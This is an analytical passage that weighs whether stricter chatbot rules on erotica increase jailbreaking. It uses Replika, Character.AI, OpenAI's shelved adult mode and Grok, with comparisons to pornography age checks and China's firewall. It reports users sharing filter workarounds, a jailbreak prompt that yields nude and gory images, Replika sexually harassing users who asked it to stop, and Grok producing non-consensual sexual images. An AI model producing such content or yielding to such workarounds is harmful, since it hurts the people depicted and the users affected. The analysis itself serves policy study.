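Replika, Luka's companion app, is a better test because Luka tightened its rules after an order from a regulator. Luka had included erotic roleplay in a subscription costing $19.99 a month or up to $299.99 for life. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, so companions that used to join in now bluntly changed the subject. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February restore the old version.

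Jailbreaking doesn't seem to have prompted the decision. If anything, users complained that the chatbot was too sexual. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi searched 35,105 negative reviews of Replika from 2017 to 2023 and found 800 that complained of sexual harassment by it. Some reviewers had told the chatbot to stop, but it didn't.

If stricter rules provoke people, Replika's subscribers should have been among the most provoked, because they had lost something they had paid for and used, often with a companion they regarded as a partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compares 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, some from before the change and some from after.

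| | Before (33 days) | After (26 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The researchers also had comparison groups, which is rare in accounts of these episodes. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after Luka removed erotic roleplay, but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after Luka added an unrelated feature in June 2023. So neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates can explain the reaction.

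The table is good evidence that users protested but weaker evidence that they left. Posts about refunds rose from about one every eleven days to about twelve a day, but someone who asks about a refund may not get one and may not leave. The posts also came from only 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users. Fabes, who studied a wider range of companion forums, calls the episode consequential but doubts that it is typical of what people discuss on them.

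The evidence on jailbreaking emerged when De Freitas and colleagues looked into why a classifier had unexpectedly found more joyful posts after the change. Many of the posts were jokes, ironic remarks or fond memories, but some were about ways around the new filter, so some users did try to get erotic roleplay back. The researchers did not count the posts about workarounds, which could have come from a dozen people or from hundreds.

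Even a count of jailbreak attempts would be hard to interpret. Subscribers had no reason to jailbreak Replika for erotic roleplay while their subscription included it, so almost any number of attempts in February would have been a rise from nearly zero. That rise would follow from the definition of a jailbreak and would not show that people had become more inclined to evade a refusal.

The partial reversal could have provided a much better test. Only users who had joined before 1 February could restore the old version. People who signed up a day apart are probably very similar, so Luka could have compared the jailbreak attempts of those on either side of the cutoff after 24 March, almost as if it had assigned the rules at random. The sample would have been small, and these users had barely experienced erotic roleplay before it disappeared, so they may have missed it less than long-standing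 subscribers did.

In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them, and to say how they would feel. Among those who imagined a colder companion, the average score for mourning was 51 out of 100 if they could not restore the original and 39 if they could. The option to go back therefore seems to soften the reaction. The researchers did not ask participants what they would do to get their companion back, so the experiment does not show whether the option also reduces jailbreaking.

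### Character.AI

Character.AI, which has more than 20 million active users, lets people create and share chatbot characters. Unlike Replika, it has restricted sexual content in several steps over years, so there is no single date for a before-and-after comparison. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* that the company wanted to make the service less sexual because so many of its users were minors.

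Demand for romance on the service is high. Of the 1,468 popular characters the researchers examined, 63% had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user. Many of these relationships are only romantic, but users who start such a story may well want to continue it past the point where the filter intervenes.

Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts by the service's users. Some complained that characters made unwanted sexual advances, but complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Users said the service's filter cut off replies halfway through and had recently started to block kissing and cuddling. They also found it inconsistent, because characters could still make degrading remarks.

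The researchers judged one complaint "far more common" than the other but give no figures for either. They aimed to capture the range of people's experiences rather than measure how common each was. The posts aren't a random sample, since 830 of them came from a search for discussions of addiction. Still, the imbalance fits the other evidence from companion forums after a service becomes stricter.

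The posts also contain the clearest evidence of jailbreaking in any of these cases. Some users asked how to get around the filter, others shared methods they had tried, and those who posted screenshots of successful attempts received praise. But not every explicit screenshot shows a successful jailbreak. Some people wrote about explicit conversations without mentioning any special effort, and the filter may have missed some scenes.

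Kieserman and colleagues did not count these posts over time, so we don't know whether they became more common as the filter became stricter. Their data also can't show the effect of Character.AI's most drastic change, a ban on users under 18, because the Reddit posts end at least ten months before the company announced it in late October 2025.

Teenagers can also evade the ban by giving a false age, which gets around a rule about who may use the service but doesn't involve writing a message that manipulates the chatbot. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to evade this way, though its evidence that young people still got in is anecdotal. If a company counted false ages as jailbreaks, a new age limit would almost certainly seem to increase jailbreaking, even if nobody wrote a jailbreak prompt.

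Actual jailbreak attempts might even fall after such a ban, because it removes many of the people who made them. Kieserman and colleagues infer from the number of teenage characters and school settings that many users were young. If teenagers made a large share of the attempts, the total could drop even if the remaining adults became more persistent. To separate these effects, the company would have to follow the same adult accounts before and after the ban.

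### Can complaints stand in for a count of attempts?

Complaints about rules also increased in a longer series of Reddit posts. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,292 posts from July 2017 to August 2025 in which people described their own romantic or sexual involvement with a chatbot. About a quarter of the posts were mainly about how companies ran their services, including filters, moderation and limits on erotic roleplay. The odds that a post was in this group rose by 36% a year. At that rate, a topic that made up 10% of posts in one year would make up about 13% the next year and 34% after five years.

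Over the same period, posts about unwanted chatbot behaviour became much less common relative to the other categories. These posts include complaints about unsolicited sexual advances, so the two trends are what we would expect if companion services had gradually become stricter. But the category also includes forgetfulness and incoherent replies, which may have declined because the models improved.

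The series can't show whether complaints jumped after a particular change, because the researchers estimated a steady yearly trend. The people who posted also changed. About nine in ten posters posted only once, and five forums, all about Replika or Character.AI, supplied 94% of the posts. One of the five is r/CharacterAI_NSFW ("not safe for work"). A new forum for people who dislike a filter could increase the share of complaints even if users in general were no more annoyed.

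Chang and colleagues also found signs of displacement. People who complained about rules often asked for or recommended services with looser moderation, and several had left one app but still used companion chatbots. This resembles the AI Dungeon episode, where people began to gather around a rival before it had anything to offer.

A refusal can lead users to complain, leave, or jailbreak the chatbot, and one response can replace another. A person who moves to a permissive service no longer needs a jailbreak, and someone who finds a reliable jailbreak has less to complain about. Jailbreaking therefore may not rise along with complaints and departures, and the public protests over Replika could have accompanied a great deal of it or very little.

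Public posts will also tend to overstate how common protest is compared with jailbreaking. People protest loudly because a protest has no effect unless it reaches the company. They have a reason to keep a jailbreak to themselves or share it privately, since it lasts longer if the company doesn't hear about it.

Jailbreak attempts are still very likely to rise somewhat when a service starts refusing erotica it used to allow. Replika's users discussed ways around the new filter within weeks, and they had little reason to do so before. But the rise may be small compared with the number of people who complain or leave, and these cases provide no evidence that refused users become more inclined to jailbreak as a service gets stricter.

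## Does jailbreaking fall when adult content is allowed?

If refusing erotica leads people to jailbreak chatbots, allowing it should reduce jailbreaking. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to allow erotica for adults on ChatGPT, which could have tested this, but it postponed the launch and then shelved it in March 2026. Jailbreaking to obtain erotica would very probably have fallen, because nobody needs a jailbreak to get something the service provides. It is less clear how many people would have gone on to jailbreak for content that remained forbidden, or how many teenagers would have tried to get past the age check.

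### OpenAI's plans for an adult mode

In the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), released that May, OpenAI told models not to produce anything unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica. According to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, OpenAI's rules at the time mostly banned even sexually suggestive material. But Brown, a columnist at the magazine *Reason*, quotes OpenAI as saying it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content in age-appropriate contexts. A spokesperson denied that the company intended to create AI-generated pornography. A few days later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wants to enable NSFW stuff like text erotica* (2024), Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI wanted to allow text erotica for personal use in most cases, while still blocking deepfakes.

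OpenAI narrowed its rule on erotica in February 2025. That month's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed models to write erotica in scientific, historical, news, creative and other contexts where it was appropriate. OpenAI also said that many users and developers supported a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to offer one. Fortune (2025) describes the update as a relaxation of the rules that OpenAI presented as a move away from "AI paternalism".

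The relaxation was smaller than it sounds. In one of the worked examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and OpenAI marked an explicit answer as a violation. Most people would call a story creative, so users could reasonably believe that the rule allowed an explicit one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, one user reported that ChatGPT now wrote fully explicit material without warnings. But when Lai tested GPT-4o that April and May, it still deflected the more explicit requests.

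Altman announced a much bigger change in October 2025. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes the post in which he promised "erotica for verified adults" in December. He explained that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how he responded to criticism of the decision by appealing to adults' freedom rather than arguing that it would reduce jailbreaking.

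Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's written rule had barely changed. The Model Spec of 27 October repeated the note about a grown-up mode word for word and changed "creative" contexts to "artistic" ones, but it revised the recommended answer to the train request. In the February version, the model could either refuse outright or write a non-explicit story. In the October version, it briefly says it can't write explicit content, then offers a story that is "non-graphic but still steamy". Offering this substitute might have reduced jailbreak attempts slightly without allowing any more explicit content.

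OpenAI didn't launch adult mode in December as planned. That month, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to a news report on LexisNexis. In early March the company postponed it again. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*, a spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults but had higher priorities. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do.

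News reports give several reasons for the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that investors saw "relatively small upside" in a feature that could damage the company's reputation, and that employees doubted it served OpenAI's mission. The system for estimating users' ages was also wrong about 10% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight outside experts, unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find ways to access adult mode. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, adds that Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president of product policy, had spoken out against the plan. OpenAI later fired Beiermeister over alleged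 sex discrimination, which Beiermeister denies. OpenAI says that the opposition to adult mode was not the reason for the firing.

The adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT could refuse explicit requests. The usage policies that took effect that November contain no blanket ban on erotica, so OpenAI's general rules permit more than ChatGPT does.

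### What a launch could have tested

An adult mode would have been the clearest test so far of whether refusals cause jailbreaking. OpenAI would have changed one rule on a known date, for reasons that had little to do with jailbreaking, on a service with 800 million weekly users. Teenagers would have stayed under the old rule as an imperfect comparison group, since they differ from adults in other ways.

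A staggered launch of adult mode would have been even more informative. OpenAI planned to introduce its age estimates in the European Union some weeks later than elsewhere (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). If it had done the same with adult mode, it could have compared jailbreaking among adults who had access with jailbreaking among European adults who were still waiting.

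Counting the accounts that attempted a jailbreak on any subject would have been more informative than counting jailbreak attempts for erotica. Much of any fall in attempts for erotica would have followed by definition, because a request for permitted content is not a jailbreak. Suppose that 1,000 adults had used jailbreaks for erotica in the month before the launch. If 900 of them never attempted another jailbreak, erotica was probably their only motive. If 500 of them instead began jailbreaking for malware or explicit images, allowing erotica would have shifted many of the attempts to other content rather than preventing them.

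OpenAI might also have learned something from the months when it had promised erotica but not delivered it. Ji, an analyst interviewed by Fortune, thought OpenAI might be using such a public announcement to show users who wanted the feature that it had heard them. From January 2026, ChatGPT was refusing those users something Altman had said they would have by then. A promise can make people feel they have a freedom to lose, which reactance requires. It also makes a refusal look less legitimate, because the company has publicly said adults should be able to have the content.

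Some users found the situation confusing. One started a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* after asking ChatGPT about the December launch and getting the reply that it would never allow explicit content again. If this kind of confusion causes jailbreaking, the number of attempts per refusal should have risen after the missed deadline, even though OpenAI hadn't tightened its rule. But some people may have stopped jailbreaking to wait for the official version. OpenAI could look for either effect in its logs, though the age estimates it introduced in January would complicate the comparison.

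### Attempts at the next limit

OpenAI's planned adult mode would have allowed explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video. It would also have kept the ban on sexual deepfakes and any sexual content involving minors. Critics of allowing adult content can therefore argue that it shifts jailbreaking toward content more dangerous than erotica.

An invented example shows how much that could matter. A strict service refuses 10,000 requests a week for erotica about fictional adults, and 450 for sexual content that would remain forbidden under any rule. As in the earlier examples, one refusal in ten leads to a jailbreak attempt. The service then allows erotica for adults, but its age check wrongly treats a tenth of adult users as minors. In the last column, access to erotica also makes people want more extreme material, and requests for forbidden content double.

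| | Erotica refused | Erotica allowed | Erotica allowed, forbidden requests double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of erotica | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals of forbidden content | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Jailbreak attempts for erotica | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak attempts for forbidden content | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| All attempts | 1,045 | 145 | 190 |
| Share for forbidden content | 4% | 31% | 47% |

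Jailbreak attempts fall by 86% when the service allows erotica. The share of attempts that seek content that is still forbidden rises from 4% to 31%, although nobody has become more interested in it. A company that looked only at the share could easily conclude that its new rule had increased users' interest in forbidden content. To detect a real increase, it would have to check whether the number of people who ask for that content had grown.

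Even if requests for forbidden content doubled, there would be far fewer jailbreak attempts than before. Those requests would have to increase 21-fold to bring the total back to 1,045. But a company may worry more about 90 attempts at the most harmful content than about 1,000 attempts at love scenes. Whether allowing adult content is worthwhile therefore depends on which attempts the company wants to prevent, as well as how many there are.

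Supporters of allowing adult content can point out that doing so makes the remaining jailbreak attempts easier to investigate. If each person makes one attempt, about 23 of every 24 people who attempt a jailbreak under the blanket ban in the example want lawful erotica. A company that suspended them all would punish many harmless users. Once it allows erotica, it can reserve severe penalties for more serious cases. OpenAI already treats sexual content involving minors this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes measures the company added in November 2026 that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), people who try to generate such material see a warning and lose access to their accounts for 24 hours. OpenAI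 permanently bans repeat offenders.

Keeping the model within the new limit is the harder problem. Under a blanket ban, the model only has to detect explicit scenes, but with an adult mode it also has to distinguish acceptable ones from unacceptable ones, even when a long story changes direction halfway through. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI's engineers trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, that were hard to filter out.

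This affects how often jailbreaks succeed as well as how often people try them. If 5% of the 45 attempts at forbidden content worked before the change and 30% worked afterwards, successes would rise from about 2 to about 14 a week, even though people wanted the same things as before. A leaky filter might even reduce jailbreaking, because people who can get forbidden material by asking for it don't need a jailbreak. The company would then see fewer attempts while its chatbot produced more of the content the company most wanted to prevent.

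A separate classifier might enforce the finer limit better than the model does. In early tests, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child abuse flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive. This suggests that a filter can become more precise without letting more abusive material through. But this classifier examines images, and human reviewers make some of the decisions. Judging where an erotic story becomes unacceptable may be harder.

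OpenAI already has a limit of this kind for text that users supply. Under the February 2025 Model Spec, the model may translate, summarise or correct a user's own explicit scene, but may not add new explicit material. This exception probably removes the motive for some jailbreak attempts, since a novelist can get help with a finished draft without one. It probably also encourages others, because someone who wants the chatbot to write the scene has a reason to test how much it will add while "correcting" one.

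### Grok and the images of January 2026

Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), is the main example of a permissive chatbot from a large developer. Thubron says it is known for its "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions. The company warns in its terms of service that Grok may respond with sexual situations if users choose certain features or use suggestive language.

In January 2026, users flooded X, Musk's social network, with images in which Grok had "undressed" real people, some of them minors. Thubron reports that several regions responded with bans and that xAI had to make changes. But Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* notes that users could still create sexualised images of people without their consent after a safety patch. The episode alarmed OpenAI's investors and so contributed to the end of ChatGPT's adult mode.

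The Grok case shows that allowing adult content doesn't by itself satisfy the demand for harmful content. Someone who wants to humiliate a real person won't accept a picture of an imaginary one instead. But the number of images doesn't measure jailbreaking. If Grok complied when people simply asked, they didn't need to get around a filter, and the images are evidence of demand and a weak filter. Even the images made after the patch could have come from both jailbreaks and ordinary requests that the new filter missed.

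It is also unclear how much Grok's tolerance of lawful erotica was to blame. Permissive rules may have attracted users who were looking for abusive images, or those users may have wanted such images anyway and chosen the image generator that was easiest to misuse. The images also appeared publicly on X, so people could copy each other's ideas whatever the rules on erotica were. Separating these explanations would require a service that allowed erotica about fictional people but strongly filtered images of real people. OpenAI's plan to allow erotica only in text would have come closer to this.

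In July 2026, the AI security company Mindgard found that people could also get past Grok's remaining limits. Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* describes a simple prompt that produced images of nude women and bloody body parts without an explicit request for either. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, thought someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people. When Axios's reporters tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually work.

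Security tests like this measure how easily a jailbreak works, not how many people try one. A researcher can find a flaw whether or not any users exploit it. Some of Mindgard's results may not have broken Grok's rules, since the terms of service warn users to expect some sexual content. The same technique had worked on ChatGPT, a much stricter service, where it produced more realistic images. The test is therefore poor evidence that permissive rules make a chatbot either easier or harder to jailbreak.

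Another problem with allowing adult content is that a scandal, a lawsuit or a regulator may later force the company to restrict it. Users will then lose something they have come to expect, as Replika's subscribers did when Luka removed erotic roleplay. OpenAI's advisers worried that users would become emotionally dependent on an erotic ChatGPT. If the advisers were right, users would also value the content more and have a stronger motive to get around any later restriction. OpenAI shelved the feature before launch, which disappointed people who were waiting for it but avoided taking an established relationship away from anyone.

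### Getting past the age check

While ChatGPT refuses erotica to everyone, teenagers get little more of it by passing for adults. An adult mode would give them a much stronger reason to try. They might enter a false birth date, borrow a parent's account or imitate how adults use the chatbot. None of this counts as a jailbreak attempt, just as giving a false age on Character.AI doesn't, so OpenAI could report a large fall in jailbreaking while many users were evading its age check.

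OpenAI relies mainly on estimates of users' ages. It doesn't verify them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026). The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that a system considers how people use their accounts, what they discuss, when they are active and how old the account is. It can place someone in the teen version even if they claimed to be an adult when they signed up, so a false birth date is less useful than on a service that takes users at their word.

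But the system makes mistakes in both directions. Engadget reports that at one point it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that about 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT every week. At that rate, about 12 million teenagers would have had adult accounts. Only some of them would have asked for erotica, but they would not have had to evade any restrictions to get it.

A more accurate age check could increase evasion. If OpenAI cut the check's error rate from 12% to 2%, another 10 million teenagers would face restrictions, and some would try to get around them. But fewer minors would probably see erotica, and that matters more for protecting them than how many try to evade the restrictions.

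The system can also mistake adults for minors. Treating doubtful cases as minors lets fewer teenagers through but restricts more adults. If about 700 million of ChatGPT's weekly users were adults and the system misclassified a tenth of them, 70 million adults would get the teenage version. They may feel singled out, and so be especially tempted to jailbreak ChatGPT.

In January 2026, OpenAI let adults in this position restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, a company that checks identities, which would be easier than jailbreaking. In the choice model from the earlier discussion of motives, a user who verifies their age gains v − s, where s is the burden of the check, including any loss of privacy. A user who tries a jailbreak gains p·v − c on average. The user will prefer the jailbreak only if s is greater than (1 − p)·v + c, assuming either option is better than giving up.

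In that model, an adult who values the erotica at 8 would prefer a jailbreak under the lax filter (p = 0.6, c = 1) only if the burden of the age check exceeded 4.2. Under the strict filter, which is harder to evade (p = 0.3, c = 2), the burden would have to exceed 7.6. Most adults might then choose the selfie, but someone who fears that a company will link their face to their sexual fantasies could reasonably rate the burden that high. An adult mode would be most likely to reduce jailbreaking if the age check were private and the filter hard to evade.

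Restrictions for teenagers may also fail even when age estimates are correct. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports on tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. The testers found that the version for teenagers did about as poorly as the previous one at alerting parents to trouble, not acting as a friend and not simply doing homework. These failures don't concern erotica, but they are a reason to test the restrictions directly rather than rely on OpenAI's description.

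### People who go elsewhere

ChatGPT users who want erotica don't have to wait for OpenAI to change its rules, because other services already allow it. The Next Web describes a market of smaller companies that attract less scrutiny. Axios reports that demand for AI-generated erotica is booming, though hard to track. It also cites Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, which found that about one in five American adults had used an AI chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. Not all of those chats were sexual, but the figure suggests that many more people are interested in this kind of roleplay than know how to jailbreak a chatbot.

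Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expects the large companies' retreat to create an opening for more entrepreneurial ones. The forecast fits earlier cases in which people who disliked new restrictions on AI Dungeon, and later on companion apps, looked for less restrictive alternatives. Some people also run open-weight models on their own computers.

The movement of users to other services weakens both the argument that strict rules cause jailbreaking and the argument that allowing erotica would reduce it. If most people who want erotica have already left a strict service, few remain to jailbreak it, and allowing erotica would prevent few attempts. In the choice model, when the strict filter was the harder one to evade, even a mediocre alternative eliminated every attempt, so allowing erotica could not have prevented any. The argument that strict rules create an incentive to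 jailbreak is therefore strongest where the alternatives are poor.

Rival chatbots that allow erotica may be poor substitutes for some people. A large company's model might write better fiction than a small roleplay service can offer. Someone who has spent months developing a character in ChatGPT can't easily move it, and a subscriber may not want to pay for another service. People with such reasons to stay probably value erotica from that particular chatbot most, and they may account for many of the remaining jailbreak attempts. Allowing erotica on the service they already use would remove their motive.

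Allowing erotica could also bring users back from smaller services. Suppose that in the example above, an adult mode attracted so many of them that requests of every kind tripled. The service would see 435 attempts a week instead of 145, still fewer than half of the 1,045 it saw under the blanket ban. Attempts at forbidden content would rise from 45 to 135, but the total across all services might be no higher, because many of those people would otherwise have made the same requests elsewhere. If the smaller services had weaker filters, their users' switch could reduce the amount of forbidden content that people obtained.

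Counting visitors to permissive services can't show whether those services reduce jailbreaking on strict ones. Some visitors may never have asked ChatGPT for erotica, while others may use a roleplay service and still jailbreak ChatGPT. The regional bans on Grok offer a possible test. If permissive services draw jailbreakers away from strict ones, attempts to get sexual content from ChatGPT should have risen in places that blocked Grok, compared with places that didn't. OpenAI could check by counting attempts in each country before and after the bans. It would have to count attempts to get images of real people separately from attempts to get erotica, because the bans cut off access to both.

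## What happened when other media blocked content?

Nobody has published such a comparison for chatbots, but researchers have made similar ones for pornography sites, social media and television. Each sudden block they studied led some people to circumvent it. Many others switched to a substitute or gave up, depending on how attached they were to what they had lost and how easily they could replace it.

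### Age checks on pornography sites in the United States

On 1 January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was pornographic. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 states had age-verification laws in force by January 2026, and the Supreme Court had upheld Texas's law 6–3.

The two largest pornography sites reacted differently to the state age-check laws. Pornhub introduced age checks in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly every other state that passed a law. XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. People who moved to XVideos are an example of displacement. People who wanted to stay with Pornhub could circumvent the law with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

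In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google searches to measure both responses. They combined data from states without a law into a "synthetic" state whose search trends had matched those of a state that later passed one. They then estimated the law's effect from the gap that opened between the two after it came into force. They registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, which made it harder to pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

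The table includes figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). One point is 1% of the search term's busiest week.

| Search term | Change over three months, all states | Average change in points, all states | Average change in points, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | −33.8 | −36.5 |
| XVideos | +48.1% | +27.9 | +24.5 |
| VPN | +23.6% | +13.3 | +3.3 |
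| porn | +4.3% | +3.5 | +0.5 |

The 48.1% rise for XVideos equals a little under a third of the searches that Pornhub lost, not nearly half, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. For example, if Pornhub starts with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, Pornhub loses 153 and XVideos gains 48, so the total falls from 400 to 295. The two sites make up only about 40% of the market, so other sites that ignored the law may have picked up some of the remaining searches that Pornhub lost.

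We can't convert the rise in VPN searches into a number of people in the same way, because people want VPNs for many reasons and a search doesn't show that anyone installed one. The first month accounted for 55% of the three-month rise in VPN searches and 38% of the rise for XVideos. If the effect had been constant, the first month would have accounted for about a third. Interest in circumvention therefore seems to have faded faster than displacement. But someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again, so the figures would look the same if everyone who installed one kept using it.

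Lang and colleagues also ran 800 versions of the analysis for each search term. VPN searches rose in 81% of these versions, while the results for Pornhub and XVideos held in at least 98%. But every exception counted from the day a law passed, when there was nothing yet to circumvent, rather than the day it took effect.

Louisiana is the most relevant state for chatbots because Pornhub stayed open there, and adults could prove their age through a system that told the site only that they were over 18. VPN searches rose by about 3 points in Louisiana, compared with 13 across all the states. The Louisiana rise is not distinguishable from zero in the main estimates, although one further test does find an effect. A smaller rise is what we would expect if people are less inclined to get around a restriction when there is a lawful way through it. But searches for Pornhub fell about as much in Louisiana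 as elsewhere, so many people seem to have preferred sites without age checks, even though Louisiana's check was fairly private.

Louisiana is only one state, and it acted first, when fewer people may have thought of using a VPN to avoid an age check. If the pattern carries over to chatbots, one that offered erotica behind an age check would face less jailbreaking than one that refused it to everyone, but it would still lose many users to services without a check.

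### Age checks in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom made age checks compulsory for pornography on 25 July 2025. The rule took effect across the whole country at once, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, compared websites instead of regions. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced checks and was broadly stable at sites that did not. But visitor numbers rose by between 8% and 365% at 10 of the 17 sites without checks in the sample. Ofcom also cites two American studies that tracked visits rather than searches and found that users had shifted to sites without checks.

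Pornhub's British visitors fell 13%, from 11.3 million in August 2024 to 9.8 million a year later, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025). Meanwhile, the number of people using VPN apps each day temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million, the UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* reports. Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* explains that this figure is based on data from Apptopia, which tracks app use.

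Part of the apparent fall in Pornhub's British traffic may be circumvention, because a British visitor who turns on a VPN appears to be abroad. Some of the roughly 750,000 extra VPN users may also not have been trying to reach pornography, because the same law led some social media services to introduce age checks.

*Nearly Half of UK Porn Users Bypass Age Checks After New Law*, a secondhand summary of survey results, suggests that users switched to sites without age checks more often than they got around the checks. It reports that 45% of pornography users had visited sites without checks and 29% had used a VPN to avoid one. These groups may overlap, and some people may have used an unchecked site because they always had.

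Ofcom also tracked the browsing of children aged 8 to 14. In one month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and 87% of the visits lasted under 30 seconds. One 14-year-old boy visited 15 sites in a single session, made some searches about circumvention, and ended on a site without an age check. Only five children who visited pornography sites were in the study both before and after the rules took effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before.

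These numbers are tiny, but they show a kind of persistence that a single company would miss. The boy mostly looked for a site that would let him in. Someone who takes the same request for erotica to five chatbots may be just as determined, but none of the five companies would record a jailbreak attempt.

### China's block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram with the Great Firewall, a system that stops people in mainland China from reaching certain foreign websites. The firewall had blocked Twitter since 2009. By most estimates, only 3% to 15% of Chinese internet users ever got past the firewall.

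Researchers sampled 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with locations in mainland China in the weeks around China's block of Instagram. The average number of users a day in the sample fell 47%, from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 afterwards. Anyone still posting from the mainland must have used a VPN or a similar tool, and many had only just acquired one. In a single day, VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. According to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*, members of one online forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials every minute.

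The effect went beyond Instagram. On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts in the mainland rose by more than 600%, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped. News of the protests can't easily explain this, because Twitter use in Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall, showed no such jump. Most newcomers to Twitter weren't looking for politics, as nearly 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to people in entertainment, the arts or sport. But by their second day, they were mentioning Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users did.

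All of this can be explained without reactance. If the block had made Instagram more attractive, it should have drawn new people, but Instagram lost nearly half its daily users in the sample. Those who stayed had received more likes and comments than those who left, which suggests they were keeping up a habit. The Open Technology Fund points out in a commentary that these people could have used a VPN before the block but did so only after it.

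The 53% figure is probably higher than the share of all Instagram users who stayed, because it counts people who posted, and they are likely to be more committed than people who only looked at pictures. It also includes people who already had a VPN. Even so, 53% is remarkably high for a country where so few people had bypassed the firewall.

The researchers thought a block was most likely to have this effect when it was sudden, the content was hard to replace, and people ran little risk of punishment for getting around it. They also noted that the government had slowed Google down for years before blocking it outright in 2014, perhaps so that users would gradually leave without looking for a VPN. Other events may also trigger a rise in circumvention. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, link a later rise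 to the pandemic.

The closest parallel among chatbots is Replika's removal of erotic roleplay that users were used to having. A gradual tightening of filters, such as Character.AI's, is more like the slowing of Google.

### Free access to a way round the firewall

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what people do with a tool for getting around censorship when they haven't just lost access to anything. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months' free use of a premium tool for getting past China's firewall. The tool otherwise cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

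Making circumvention free and easy did very little on its own. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated that within a week. The tool's logs of visits to foreign websites show that the students who received no further encouragement spent almost no time on blocked news sites.
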